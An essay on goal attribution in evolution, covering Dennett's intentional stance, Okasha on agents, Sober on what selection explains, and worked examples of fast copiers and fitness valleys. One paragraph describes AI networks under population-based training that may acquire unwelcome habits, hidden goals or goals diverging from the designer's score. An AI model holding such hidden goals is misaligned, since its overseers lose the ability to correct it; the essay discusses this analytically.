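# Do goals belong to populations or only to their members? Goal attribution in natural selection, evolutionary search and AI model families

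## Members, populations, lineages and processes: what could have a goal

Natural selection is the process in which some kinds of living thing leave more offspring than others and so become more common. Biologists and laypeople describe its products in terms of goals. They say that a wing is for flying, that a swallow goes south to escape the cold, or that a species adapts in order to survive. A claim that a particular thing has a particular goal is a goal attribution. Some goal attributions are about a single animal. Others are about a whole population, a line of descent or selection itself, and these are harder to assess because a population can move steadily towards an outcome even when none of its members does.

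### A population that changes while its members stay the same

A hypothetical population has 10,000 individual members. A hundred of them, or 1 per cent, belong to a fast type that copies itself at a rate of 1.1 per generation, so 100 become 110. The other 9,900 copy themselves at a rate of 1.0, so their number stays the same. Every copy is identical to its parent.

If p is the fast type's share of the population, its share one generation later is 1.1p / (1.1p + 1.0(1 − p)). The slow type's share has the same denominator, so dividing one share by the other cancels it, and the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of exactly 1.1 each generation. The odds start at 1 to 99 and must exceed 99 to 1 for the fast type to pass 99 per cent. This requires 1.1^t > 99 × 99 = 9,801, where t is the number of generations, so t must exceed 96.4. The fast type passes half in generation 49 and 99 per cent in generation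 97.

The average copying rate in the population has risen from 1.001 to 1.099, although no member has sped up. The 9,900 slow members are still there, beside about a million fast ones. The fast type's starting share hardly affects the outcome. If it begins at one in a million, it passes 99 per cent in generation 194. If a disaster cuts its share from 99 per cent to 10, it passes 99 per cent again 72 generations later.

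Biologists call this selection, meaning differences in copying or survival that are due to differences between members. It requires that members vary, that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that the variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Without variation, there is no faster type to spread. Without inheritance, each newborn has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being fast whoever its parent was, so the share stays at 1 per cent. If the two types differ only in colour and both copy at 1.0, the odds stay at 1 to 99, apart from luck. A type's fitness is its expected number of copies, here 1.1 or 1.0. Luck can also shift a population, especially a small one, but that is not selection. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, lists such sampling errors separately, along with mutation and migration.

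Ayala also gives a laboratory example, in which a few cells of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a cubic centimetre of liquid multiply to two or three billion within hours. Resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin arises by spontaneous mutation in about one cell in a hundred million, so some twenty to thirty cells are resistant before anyone adds the drug. Only those cells survive the drug, and within a few more hours they multiply into several billion resistant bacteria. This strain cannot grow without the amino acid histidine, but about four cells in a hundred million lose that need by mutation. When the experimenter moves the resistant cells to a plate with streptomycin and no histidine, about a hundred of them start colonies. The chance of both mutations occurring together in one cell is about four in ten million billion, but the population acquires both in two steps, without any bacterium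 trying for either.

### The candidates

In the arithmetic above, the members show little sign of having a goal, though they are the obvious place to look for one. A fast copier would copy at the same rate if every slow one vanished, and nothing in the description implies that it has an interest in the 99 per cent.

A group is a set of members that interact and may succeed or fail together, such as a wolf pack. The worked case contains no groups, since one member's copying has no effect on another's, but groups in nature are serious candidates for having goals. The zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) was willing to count a pair of breeding birds as a single "individual" because their joint actions follow, so to speak, one program. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, extends this idea to ant colonies. Williams, however, in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, suspected that people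 humanise groups of organisms partly by loose analogy with human organisations and partly because they wish to find a moral order in nature, though such a wish is not evidence for or against any particular colony having a goal.

The population is the whole set of fast and slow members, and its share of fast members rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A lineage is an ancestor together with its line of descendants through time. By generation 97, a fast founder has on average more than 10,000 living descendants, and a slow founder has one. A trend in the population need not be a trend in any lineage. Here every lineage breeds true, and the population changes only because some lineages have grown and others have not.

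Another candidate is the selecting process. In the worked case, this process is just the copying of members at two different rates, with no separate party that inspects them and picks the winners. So if the process has a goal, it has to show in the pattern of copying.

The last candidate is someone outside the population. Suppose a breeder wants fast copiers and arranges the food so that they copy at 1.1 and the rest at 1.0. The breeder certainly has a goal, but the percentages in every generation are the same as before, so nobody could infer the breeder's presence from them. Ayala marks the difference by calling the end-directedness of tools and machines "external", because it comes from someone's intention, and that of organisms "internal", because natural selection accounts for it.

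A breeder's goal can also differ from the selection criterion, the property that determines which members leave copies, whether or not anyone chose that property. For example, a breeder who wants gentle dogs but breeds only the ones that never bark is selecting for quiet dogs.

### Goals, functions and mere results

Anything a process brings about is a result, but most results are nobody's goal. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complains that philosophers have used the Greek word *telos* for both a goal and a mere endpoint. A rainstorm ends and night gives way to day, but neither process is directed toward its endpoint in the way that a fertilised egg's development is directed toward an adult.

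A function is what a feature is for. In biology, this usually means the effect that led selection to spread or keep the feature. Ayala's example is the peacock's plumage, which has the function of attracting a mate and pleases people only by accident. Parts and traits of every kind can have functions, but only things that do something can have goals. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have.

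The function of a behaviour is often also its goal. A bird's courtship dance, for example, has attracting a mate as both. But the two can differ. Okasha discusses an example, first put forward by the philosopher Larry Wright, of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps indicate that the plankton are tracking a level of light. Wright thought the function of the movement was to maintain a steady oxygen supply, but Okasha says it is more likely to be safety from predators, which varies with the light. On either account, the movement is directed at a level of light but exists because it provides oxygen or safety.

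In the worked case, the 99 per cent figure is a result. If an enzyme makes the fast type fast, the enzyme also has a function, since by generation 97 it is nearly everywhere because of what it did for earlier bearers. Neither the result nor the function is enough to give the population a goal.

### Four senses of having a goal

Part of the trouble is that "having a goal" has at least four senses, and people slide from one to another.

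- Directed behaviour: reaching the same end from many starting points, and returning to course after a disturbance. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees on a mild morning or a freezing one, and does so again after someone opens a window.
- As-if agency: being usefully described and predicted as though choosing means to an end. A gardener who says that a houseplant "wants" the light can predict which way it will lean.
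- Selected purpose: having a feature that exists because of what it did for earlier bearers. People have eyes because seeing helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
- Represented goal: containing an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides action towards it. Someone who fancies a cup of tea has the tea in mind while filling the kettle.

A thing may have a goal in one of these senses but not in another. A thermostat shows directed behaviour but has no selected purpose in the biological sense, because an engineer designed it. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and biologists find it convenient to say that they want the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha accepts the convenience but denies that the bee literally wants anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. The bee has as-if agency without a represented goal.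 Experiments that Okasha reports found that *Portia* spiders follow a rule of thumb even when they appear to plan. They make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, but steer at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their view. Okasha and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have both considered whether natural selection itself deserves an as-if description.

Mayr's account of a warbler's migration shows that the purpose for which a behaviour was selected can be very different from anything going on inside the animal. The warbler left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Mayr identifies the proximate causes as the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass that had just arrived from the north. The ultimate causes are that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that selection over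 many thousands of generations has given them a constitution that responds to such signals. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler lacked that constitution and stayed. These causes explain the warbler's departure without requiring it to have any idea of starvation.

The population of fast and slow copiers does best on directed behaviour, since it reaches 99 per cent fast copiers from almost any start and recovers after a setback. But this sense of having a goal is easy to satisfy. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account Okasha reviews, had to add a special condition to exclude it. Other writers explain direction differently. According to field theory, for example, it comes from a larger structure around the moving thing. The behaviour also doesn't settle which goal the population would have, because spreading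 the fast type and raising the average copying rate fit the same 97 generations equally well.

There is less reason to say that the population has a goal in the remaining senses. Describing it as though it wanted to copy faster adds nothing to what we can already predict from the two rates. It has no selected purpose as a population, because no earlier populations competed to leave copies of themselves. Nothing in the population represents the figure of 99 per cent.

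### The standard view in biology

Most biologists hold that organisms are goal-directed and that evolution is not. The vocabulary for this distinction dates from 1958, when Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems. He wanted to describe end-directedness without treating the end as a cause of what leads up to it (quoted in Hennig 2011). The word caught on quickly. *The Role of Teleonomy in Evolution* reports that speakers at the Darwin Centennial in Chicago used "teleonomy" for the organism's direction towards reproduction and kept "teleology" for the supposed direction of evolution towards goals.

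Many biologists adopted the argument of Mayr, who wrote in 1961 that an individual that "has been 'programmed'" can act purposefully but historical processes cannot. His *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974) developed this into a classification, which MacNeill summarises. A program directs a teleonomic process, such as a zygote growing into an adult or a beaver building a dam. The program, chiefly the one in an organism's DNA, exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to influence the process. A teleomatic process reaches its end state through natural law alone, as when a hot iron bar cools or a rock falls. Evolution produces programs, but no program directs evolution itself, and selection acts on variation that already exists, without regard to future needs.

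The program is the weak point of this account. Okasha calls it at best a metaphor, because genes constantly respond to their surroundings and do not simply issue instructions, and thinks an inner state representing the endpoint would serve better. Under that criterion, evolution still does not count as goal-directed, since no one has identified such a state in a population or in selection. But this means only that evolution lacks a represented goal, and it could still show directed behaviour.

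Ayala had already argued for a compromise in which natural selection is a mechanistic process but is teleological in having an end, increased reproductive efficiency. It has no tendency towards any particular kind of organism. Desert plants, for example, all risk drying out, but cacti store water in barrel-shaped stems, some plants stay leafless until it rains, and others complete their whole life in the few wet weeks and survive dry periods as seed. Most past species have died out, which is hard to reconcile with a plan. One could reply to Ayala, using Mayr's distinction between goals and endpoints, that higher reproductive efficiency is only where selection tends to end. But Mayr (1983) overstated the agreement when he declared modern authors unanimous that adaptation is not teleological, since Ayala had argued in print that biology cannot explain adaptations without teleology.

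People who train AI systems by selection have the same candidates for what has a goal. In population-based training, altered copies of strong neural networks replace weak ones, so there is variation, inheritance and differential copying. If the surviving networks share an unwelcome habit, each of them may represent a goal. The habit may also have spread through copying alone, as the fast copiers did, with no goal anywhere in the population. Or the score that decided which networks were copied may have differed from what its designer wanted. Searching a network for a hidden goal helps only if it has one, and correcting the score may come too late for networks that already have goals of their own.

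## Arguments for and against treating natural selection as an agent

The warbler that left New Hampshire in August did not know about starvation, but there was still a good reason for it to leave. Daniel Dennett thinks biologists may credit such reasons to natural selection, which he often calls "Mother Nature". He is treating selection as if it were an agent, since in his view it does not think.

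### The intentional stance

Dennett's case rests on a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes his description of the method. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a passenger can predict that a driver who sees an obstacle will brake, without knowing anything about the driver's nerves and muscles.

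Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two simpler ones. The physical stance uses only causes and effects. The design stance assumes that a thing has a function and is well built for it. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, illustrates the design stance with an archaeologist who digs up a hammer head and infers the shape of the missing handle from the hole. One could take the intentional stance towards an oxygen atom and say that it bonds with two hydrogen atoms because it wants to complete its electron shell, but von Bülow points out that this adds almost nothing to the chemistry. When the intentional stance makes prediction much easier, Dennett says that it has picked out a "real pattern". He requires nothing more of an agent, so he thinks a thermostat and an adult human differ only in complexity. Other researchers have since tried to build formal measures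 on this idea.

Dennett's best-known biological example is the broken-wing display of ground-nesting birds. When a predator comes near, the parent flutters along as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it away from the nest. Dennett wrote out the reasoning that would justify this. The bird cannot protect its chicks from a predator that finds them, and this predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would chase an adult bird instead, but only if it thought it had a fair chance of a catch, which it would if the bird seemed unable to fly. So the bird should pretend to have a broken wing.

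Selection can produce the display without the bird going through these steps. Suppose that some parents happen to flap about clumsily when a fox approaches. Foxes follow the clumsy parents more often, so more of those parents' chicks survive, and the chicks inherit the tendency. In each generation, the parents that look easiest to catch, while staying just out of reach, lose the fewest broods. Eventually the display fits every step of the argument. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". He says that Mother Nature ("That is to say: nobody") recognised this one, if the bird and its ancestors did not.

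Researchers can use this reasoning to predict that the display will be rare among birds whose nests are out of reach and that a parent will stop displaying once the predator is far enough away. But the agent in the reasoning is the bird, which has the chicks and needs the predator to chase it. Selection has no part in the argument, so it isn't obvious what we gain by adding Mother Nature as a second agent who appreciates the reasoning.

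### Organisms as agents, and selection as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of attributing goals in evolution. Type 1 thinking treats something that has evolved, usually an organism, as an agent with goals, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away. Type 2 thinking treats the process of selection as the agent, as when a biologist says that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines. Interviewed on the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha called type 1 scientifically justifiable in certain cases and type 2 "generally not good".

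He allows type 1 thinking only where there is what he calls unity of purpose. An organism has this if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness, and so work together. He takes the idea from human psychology. When someone has multiple personalities, it is hard to say what that person believes or wants, or whether they are one person at all. An organism whose traits had evolved towards conflicting ends would raise the same difficulty.

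Most organisms meet the condition because most of their genes are passed on only when the organism reproduces. A gene in a bird's liver cells and a gene in its wing muscles both reach the next generation only through the bird's eggs or sperm, so a variant of either gene usually spreads by helping the bird reproduce. Okasha says that the vast majority of living organisms effectively suppress conflict among their genes.

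Some flowering plants are exceptions. Genes in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, stop them from making pollen, though the plants may still grow stamens, the organs that normally produce it. This makes little sense as a strategy of the plant. But mitochondria pass to offspring only through the mother, so pollen doesn't spread mitochondrial genes, and a mitochondrial gene that diverts resources from pollen to seeds leaves more copies. Okasha thinks we can usefully treat the gene as the agent here. He means this metaphorically, since DNA is a fairly inert molecule and doesn't literally meet any of his definitions of an agent.

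He is stricter about groups, because their members' interests tend to conflict. He accepts only groups that resemble a single organism, as some insect colonies do. He also rejects the mating pair, although Mayr was willing to call a breeding pair of birds an individual. The two parents share an interest in their chicks, but each can gain in ways that harm the other.

In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which thing is the agent. People have many conflicting motives, and we still treat them as agents except in extreme cases. If unity comes in degrees, we could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondrial genes. Wilson also describes fire ants in which workers with one version of a gene behead queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. We can describe this as the gene removing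 a competitor, but it works just as well to treat the whole ants as the agents. This is a good objection to any sharp boundary, but it doesn't undermine Okasha's treatment of ordinary organisms, such as birds and cacti, as agents.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2019) is less cautious than Okasha about type 1 thinking. According to Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Gardner believes that a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher identifies the organism as the agent and maximising its fitness as its agenda. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Whether selection maximises fitness is a mathematical question that Gardner and Okasha could settle without deciding whether to call anything an agent.

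Okasha objects that type 2 thinking gives people false beliefs about evolution. Darwin wrote that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" the living world, and told his readers not to worry about the metaphor. Okasha thinks this was cavalier, because many early readers had not grasped that the process has no foresight and does not strive towards anything. The metaphor also makes the simplest kind of selection look typical. In that kind, a few variants compete in a constant environment, the best one takes over, and average fitness rises to a maximum. The fast and slow copiers behave like this, so it is fair to describe selection among them as an agent trying to improve the population. But Okasha says the assumptions behind this description almost never hold in nature. If a variant spreads by harming its rivals, for example, average fitness can fall while selection continues.

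Mother Nature also fits Okasha's condition poorly. Selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes. Von Bülow remarks that a single agent behind both would have to be schizophrenic, and he thinks defenders of Mother Nature would do better to discuss one population at a time. In his essay on Okasha, Veit agrees that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, though he grants that it can help learners and notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

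### Whether "selection for" needs a mind

Dennett's account requires selection to be more than a record of which animals lived. He says that selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another, without representing the choice or the reasons. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that a mindless process could do this, first in a 2008 paper and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

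His argument starts from traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If every heart that pumped also thumped, the same animals had both traits, so animals with pumping hearts left as many offspring as animals with thumping hearts. Yet biologists say there was selection for pumping and none for thumping, and he asks what justifies picking one over the other.

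Someone who bred animals for strong circulation would be selecting for hearts that pump and might not care about the noise they make, even if every heart had always done both, because people want things under one description and not another. Natural selection has no wants, and the same animals survive under either description. A law of nature that pumping raises fitness, whatever comes with it, might distinguish the two. But Fodor did not believe in such laws, because the same trait can help one animal and harm another, depending on the rest of its body and where it lives. He concluded that "selection for" a trait requires either a mind or a law, and that natural selection has neither, so the theory cannot explain why animals have the traits they do. He was not arguing that natural selection is an agent.

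The usual reply is that "selection for" is a claim about causes. This reply relies on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a toy that sorts balls. The toy has several levels, and the holes in each floor are smaller than those in the floor above. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of the smallest balls are green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they get through, but selection *for* being small, because their size lets them through.

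We can test this by changing one property and leaving the other alone. A small ball painted red still falls to the bottom, and a large ball painted green still gets stuck. To apply the same test to the fast copiers, suppose the enzyme that speeds up their copying comes with a blue pigment, so that every fast member is blue and every slow one is white. An experimenter bleaches some fast members and dyes some slow ones blue. If the bleached members still copy at 1.1 and the dyed ones at 1.0, then there was selection for the enzyme and only selection of the blue color.

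Fodor objected that what *would* happen to a bleached member cannot influence a process in which nobody bleaches anything. It doesn't have to, because the enzyme was speeding up copying all along, and the experiment is how we find out. The claim also doesn't need a law that covers every organism. Streptomycin resistance spreads where there is streptomycin and may be a burden elsewhere, but a biologist can establish that it spreads there without knowing its effects elsewhere.

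I think this answers Fodor, but it gives selection only a cause, not a goal. The toy passes every test that the enzyme passes, and nobody thinks it wants small balls. The reply does support attributing a selected purpose to the traits of members, since hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals to live. Selection also still differs from a breeder. A person can care about one property and ignore another even when the two are impossible to separate in principle, such as having three sides and having three angles, which a purely causal process cannot do.

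In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) resists a critic's claim that biologists can establish "selection for" without any thought of what Mother Nature had in mind, and stresses how hard it is in practice to identify real cases. It is hard, because no one can experiment on an extinct ancestor, so biologists often argue from what would have been a good design for it. But this is a fact about the biologists' evidence and doesn't affect why the ancestors died or bred. There may also sometimes be no single thing that a trait was selected for. Von Bülow imagines a population in which good eyesight first spreads because it helps animals avoid predators and later because it helps them choose mates. For a time, the right answer could be half of each, which would be awkward as an account of a chooser's reason but is ordinary when two causes are at work.

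### Darwinian paranoia

A separate worry is that agent talk is hard to stop once it starts. In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith borrowed the biologist Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of finding "reasons, plots, and strategies" behind every evolutionary outcome. He thinks that agent talk engages the powerful skills we use to deal with other people, and that an agenda feels like a better explanation than a list of causes, whether or not it is one. Veit supports this with a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a square. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals.

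Godfrey-Smith also thinks the habit distorts theory. A goal that takes thousands of generations to reach needs an owner that lasts that long. Organisms die too soon, so anyone who pictures evolution as the pursuit of goals will look for something that lasts, and genes last in the form of copies. But evolution can go on without anything that lasts, as long as new members of a population resemble old ones to some degree. He doesn't object to asking what would happen to a particular mutation in a particular population, since that question requires no agents.

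Dennett replied in a symposium on the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*), where he called the phrase a brilliant stroke of propaganda. Godfrey-Smith had complained that agent talk mixes the literal and the metaphorical. Dennett agreed but considered this a strength, because he thought no sharp line divides real agents from as-if ones. He had expected many cases in which agent talk had misled biologists, but found none in the book. He did find Godfrey-Smith using agent talk himself, writing about cells whose activities the larger organism has "suppressed" and about the alignment of "reproductive interests".

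The demand for examples was fair, and Veit tried to meet it. His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still beaker, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, and as they multiply the mat falls apart. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also save the mat, because they can swim off and found new ones. In later laboratory experiments, Rainey and other colleagues found that groups did better with a life cycle that used cheats than with one that purged them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made the idea hard to see. He cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who prefers to speak of producers and non-producers. Tarnita gives a second example, a strain of *Myxococcus xanthus* that could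 form viable spores only in the company of other strains, but later mutated into a form that could do so by itself and outcompeted the others.

Veit draws two dangers from these cases and from the argument about genes. Agent talk can discourage hypotheses that do not fit the story, and it can bring back the belief that each living thing has a fixed nature and one true goal. The evidence for the first danger is thin. Rainey and Kerr came up with the new idea while still using the word "cheats", which is in the title of the paper that proposed it, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have had the idea if they had used another word. Veit says only that agent talk makes such ideas less attractive. The examples also concern cells described as agents, which is type 1 thinking, so they are little evidence that talk of Mother Nature has misled anyone. Okasha's point about people who think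 evolution is heading somewhere is better evidence for that.

### A simpler stance for selection

Von Bülow accepts Dennett's stances for people and animals but thinks that natural selection needs a simpler one. He tries to apply the intentional stance to Mother Nature, which means giving her desires and beliefs. Her desire is easy to supply, since she "wants" members that reproduce well compared with others in the population. Her beliefs would be facts about what helps. She "believes" that good eyesight helps one population to survive and that eyes waste resources in another that lives in dark caves.

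He then asks how Mother Nature could be wrong. Beliefs help explain what people do partly because they can be false, as when a driver presses the clutch thinking it is the brake. Mother Nature could be wrong only by chance, for example if lightning kept striking the birds with the best eyesight. In a large population over many generations, this is so unlikely that biologists who saw good eyesight disappear would look for a hidden disadvantage instead. Her settled "beliefs" therefore always match the facts, so we can explain the outcome from the facts without mentioning beliefs.

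This argument is weaker for small populations, where chance quite often spreads a harmful variant to every member. The probability of this depends on the size of the population and how harmful the variant is, and calling it a mistake by Mother Nature doesn't help to calculate it.

Von Bülow thinks the design stance also assumes too much, because nobody and nothing designed selection. Selection is slow and wasteful, and even the worst options get tested on live animals. He proposes a "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps filtering a set of things for some quality and makes progress in the long run. This stance applies equally to genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that solve problems by copying and varying the best candidate solutions.

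The selection stance alone doesn't explain why a bird can save its chicks by fluttering on the ground as if its wing were broken. A biologist still has to consider what a fox wants and what would fool it. Von Bülow concedes this and says that the higher stances apply to the organisms, while the process that sorts them needs only the lower selection stance. He describes his arguments as persuasive at best. Still, his proposal keeps the whole explanation of the broken-wing display and removes only the idea of Mother Nature as an agent.

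### A lineage stuck on the lower of two peaks

The clearest way to compare selection with an agent is to find a case where they would behave differently. Suppose a simple organism has two genes, each with an old and a new version. Members with both old versions copy themselves at a rate of 1.00 per generation. Either new version alone lowers this rate to 0.95, but the two together raise it to 1.10. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape. In this case, the old pair sits on a low peak and the new pair on a higher one, with a valley between them.

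Nearly all members start with the old pair. When one acquires a single new version, its line shrinks by 5 per cent a generation, and after 50 generations it has on average less than a tenth of a descendant (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). In a population that stays at a billion, with each mutation arising once in a hundred million copyings, ten new carriers of each version appear per generation. Each founds a line of about 20 members in total before it dies out, so about 200 carriers of each version are alive at any time. A second mutation will turn one of these 400 into a double carrier about once in 250,000 generations, and that one may still die by accident. Without the 5 per cent disadvantage, carriers could become far more common and the wait would be shorter, so selection delays the population's move to the higher peak.

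An agent who knew the four copying rates would cross the valley on purpose. Suppose the whole lineage took on one new version and copied at the lower rate for 20 generations until the second arrived. With room to grow, its numbers would fall to about 36 per cent of what they would otherwise have been. Copying at 1.10 would then make up the loss in another 11 generations, and by generation 100 the lineage would be more than 700 times larger than if it had stayed put. Plant breeders make a similar trade when they cross a crop with a wild relative to gain resistance to a disease. The first generations yield poorly, but the breeders keep them because they expect later generations to do better.

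Ayala's bacteria acquired two mutations in a row without any such sacrifice, because the experimenter, who supplied all the foresight, made each one an advantage in turn. Populations can sometimes cross a valley without an experimenter's help, if the first mutation spreads by chance or a change in the environment removes the valley. Selection may also favour lineages that are better at producing useful variation, as some experimenters have tried to show. In all these cases, no member with a lower copying rate spreads because of what its descendants might become.

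Taking the intentional stance towards selection in the usual way gives the wrong prediction in this case. If Mother Nature wants high reproduction and believes the truth about the four rates, she ought to cross. A defender could say that she doesn't know about the higher peak, or that she wants only to beat today's rivals. With a human breeder, we could test which explanation was right by describing the higher peak and watching what the breeder did, but we can't describe it to selection. Both repairs give the right prediction, but only because we fitted them to a rule we already had, which is to compare the present copying rates.

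Dennett accepts that selection lacks foresight but argues that engineers differ from it only in degree. He points out in his 1993 reply that some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and will use a good solution if it happens to occur to them. This shows that an agent need not be far-sighted. But even a dull engineer can put up with a worse prototype for a week after hearing that it will lead to a better one, and selection cannot do this.

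Dennett also conceded a good deal about prediction in his reply. The critic had claimed that principles of optimal design predict how snails will evolve in response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett answered that the snails may or may not evolve the best response, and that if they don't, they may die out and take the parasite with them, or both may go on as they are. He said that there are no guarantees, "only the rationales of hindsight". By contrast, the intentional stance was worth taking towards the driver because the passenger could use it to predict that the car would stop.

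## Arguments about what selection explains: the population or its members

Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* that natural selection explains the make-up of a population and not the traits of its members. His example is a school that lets children into a classroom only if they can already read. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can. Someone taught him, and he would be able to read even if the school had turned him away. Similarly, selection explains why 99 in every 100 copiers are fast by generation 97, but any particular fast copier is fast because its parent was fast and copying is exact.

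Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, sets out Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits rather than that same organism having different ones. On this view, selection can still explain why the organism exists, or why there are so many like it. Helgeson argues that Bence Nanay, a prominent critic, did not address this claim.

In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) gives a reason to hope that Sober is wrong. A biologist could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws, and still be amazed at how well they suit it to catching insects in trees. If selection cannot explain why this particular chameleon fits its surroundings, it is hard to see what else could.

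### Selection that builds on its own results

Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 and 1995 that selection is cumulative. The survivors of one round are the parents in the next, so natural selection affects which variants turn up next, unlike a school's admission rule, which has no effect on which children learn to read the following year.

Ayala's example of bacteria shows how large this effect can be. When only about 25 cells were resistant to streptomycin, the chance that one of them could also grow without histidine was about one in a million. After the drug had killed the rest and the resistant cells had multiplied into billions, about a hundred of them could grow without it. The mutation rate had not changed, but the second mutation could now occur in a hundred million times as many resistant cells.

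Sober's view has room for this, because the origin of a new type is a fact about the population. His 1995 reply to Neander, which Birch reconstructs, was about particular members. He imagined a small family tree of organisms with one parent each. Organism 3 has a good version of a trait and leaves two offspring, 4 and 5, while organism 2 has a bad version and leaves none. Selection explains why organism 3 had offspring and organism 2 did not. But 4 and 5 would have had the good version even if organism 2 had also reproduced, and even if organism 3 had left more offspring.

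Sober compared this to ordering dessert. His sweet tooth explains why he has a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream. Birch agrees that explaining why something exists isn't enough to explain what it is like. Otherwise we could explain a man's opposable thumb by saying his ancestors did well because they had an appendix. Likewise, the drug explains why one of the hundred double mutants had ancestors that survived. But the cell is resistant because it inherited resistance, and it can do without histidine because of a mutation that the drug did not cause.

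### Whether a member could have had other parents

Joel Pust pointed out that Sober's answer needs an extra premise. If organism 4 could have been the offspring of a parent with the bad version, then different selection might have given it the bad version. Sober therefore has to assume that organism 4 could not have had any other parent. Many philosophers accept this about people, since a child born to a different couple would seem to be a different child. The problem does not arise in the classroom example, because Sam exists before he applies and could have failed to learn.

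Population genetics doesn't settle the matter either, because it predicts how many members of each type there will be but has no rule for deciding which of them would have been organism 4 if history had gone differently. One could also go further than Sober and hold that a member with different genes would have been a different member. Then nothing could explain why a member has its genes rather than others, and the reason would have little to do with selection.

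Birch grants Sober the premise about parents but objects to his test. Sober assumes that selection helps to explain why a member has one trait rather than another only if opposite selection would have given it the other trait. Birch imagines a traveller who cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got the traveller there, so by this test neither helps to explain the failure. The test goes wrong in biology too. Suppose that a moth is dark because its parents carried the gene for dark colour, and that pale moths nearly always die before breeding. If its parents had been pale, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. Sober's test therefore has the absurd implication that its parents' genes do not help to explain its colour.

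Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which we work out the most plausible way the other outcome could have happened and then see what would have had to be different. For a member of the lineage stuck on the lower of two peaks to have both new genes instead of both old ones, two mutations would have had to occur among its ancestors, and selection would have had to spare carriers of just one mutation. Selection against those carriers therefore helps explain why the member has the old genes. Birch thinks the same holds for why a bat has fur rather than feathers, since selection would have removed the intermediate forms.

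Birch's argument gives less support to the claim that selection explains why the fast copiers are fast. Slow copiers survive well, so a fast member could most easily have been slow by having a slow ancestor, with no change in selection. If Birch is right, selection helps to explain why members lack traits that their ancestors could have reached only by crossing a fitness valley, but it often doesn't explain why they have one of two traits that are a single step apart. Stegmann also looks for a middle position in *What can natural selection explain?*. He argues that selection can explain one kind of fact about an individual and its traits, but Birch reports that he agrees with Sober about why an individual has one trait rather than another.

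### What happens to selected purposes

The theory behind selected purposes appears to need the explanation that Sober rejects. According to this selected-effects theory of function, which Neander and Ruth Millikan defended, a trait is for whatever effect led selection to favour traits of its kind. The theory explains how a trait can fail, since a heart that has stopped pumping is still for pumping if selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) describes how philosophers have extended the theory to thoughts and perceptions, so that an inner state that misinforms an animal is failing to do what selection favoured states of its kind for doing. If this is right, selected purposes could help to explain represented goals.

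People often summarise the theory by saying that hearts are there because they pump. Sober accepts this if it means that hearts are common because they pumped. He defined adaptation in the same way, calling a trait an adaptation for a task in a population if it became prevalent there because of selection for it, and if its advantage came from helping with that task. But his view rules out the claim that one woman, Ann, has a heart because her ancestors' hearts pumped. Ann has a heart because of her genes and her development in the womb.

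So the selected-effects theory is compatible with Sober's view if the history of selection explains why hearts are common and what Ann's heart is for, without explaining why Ann has one. The drawback is that "people have eyes because seeing helped their ancestors" is then true of people in general but may be false of Ann. Neander can avoid this drawback, since she thinks selection also explains members' traits.

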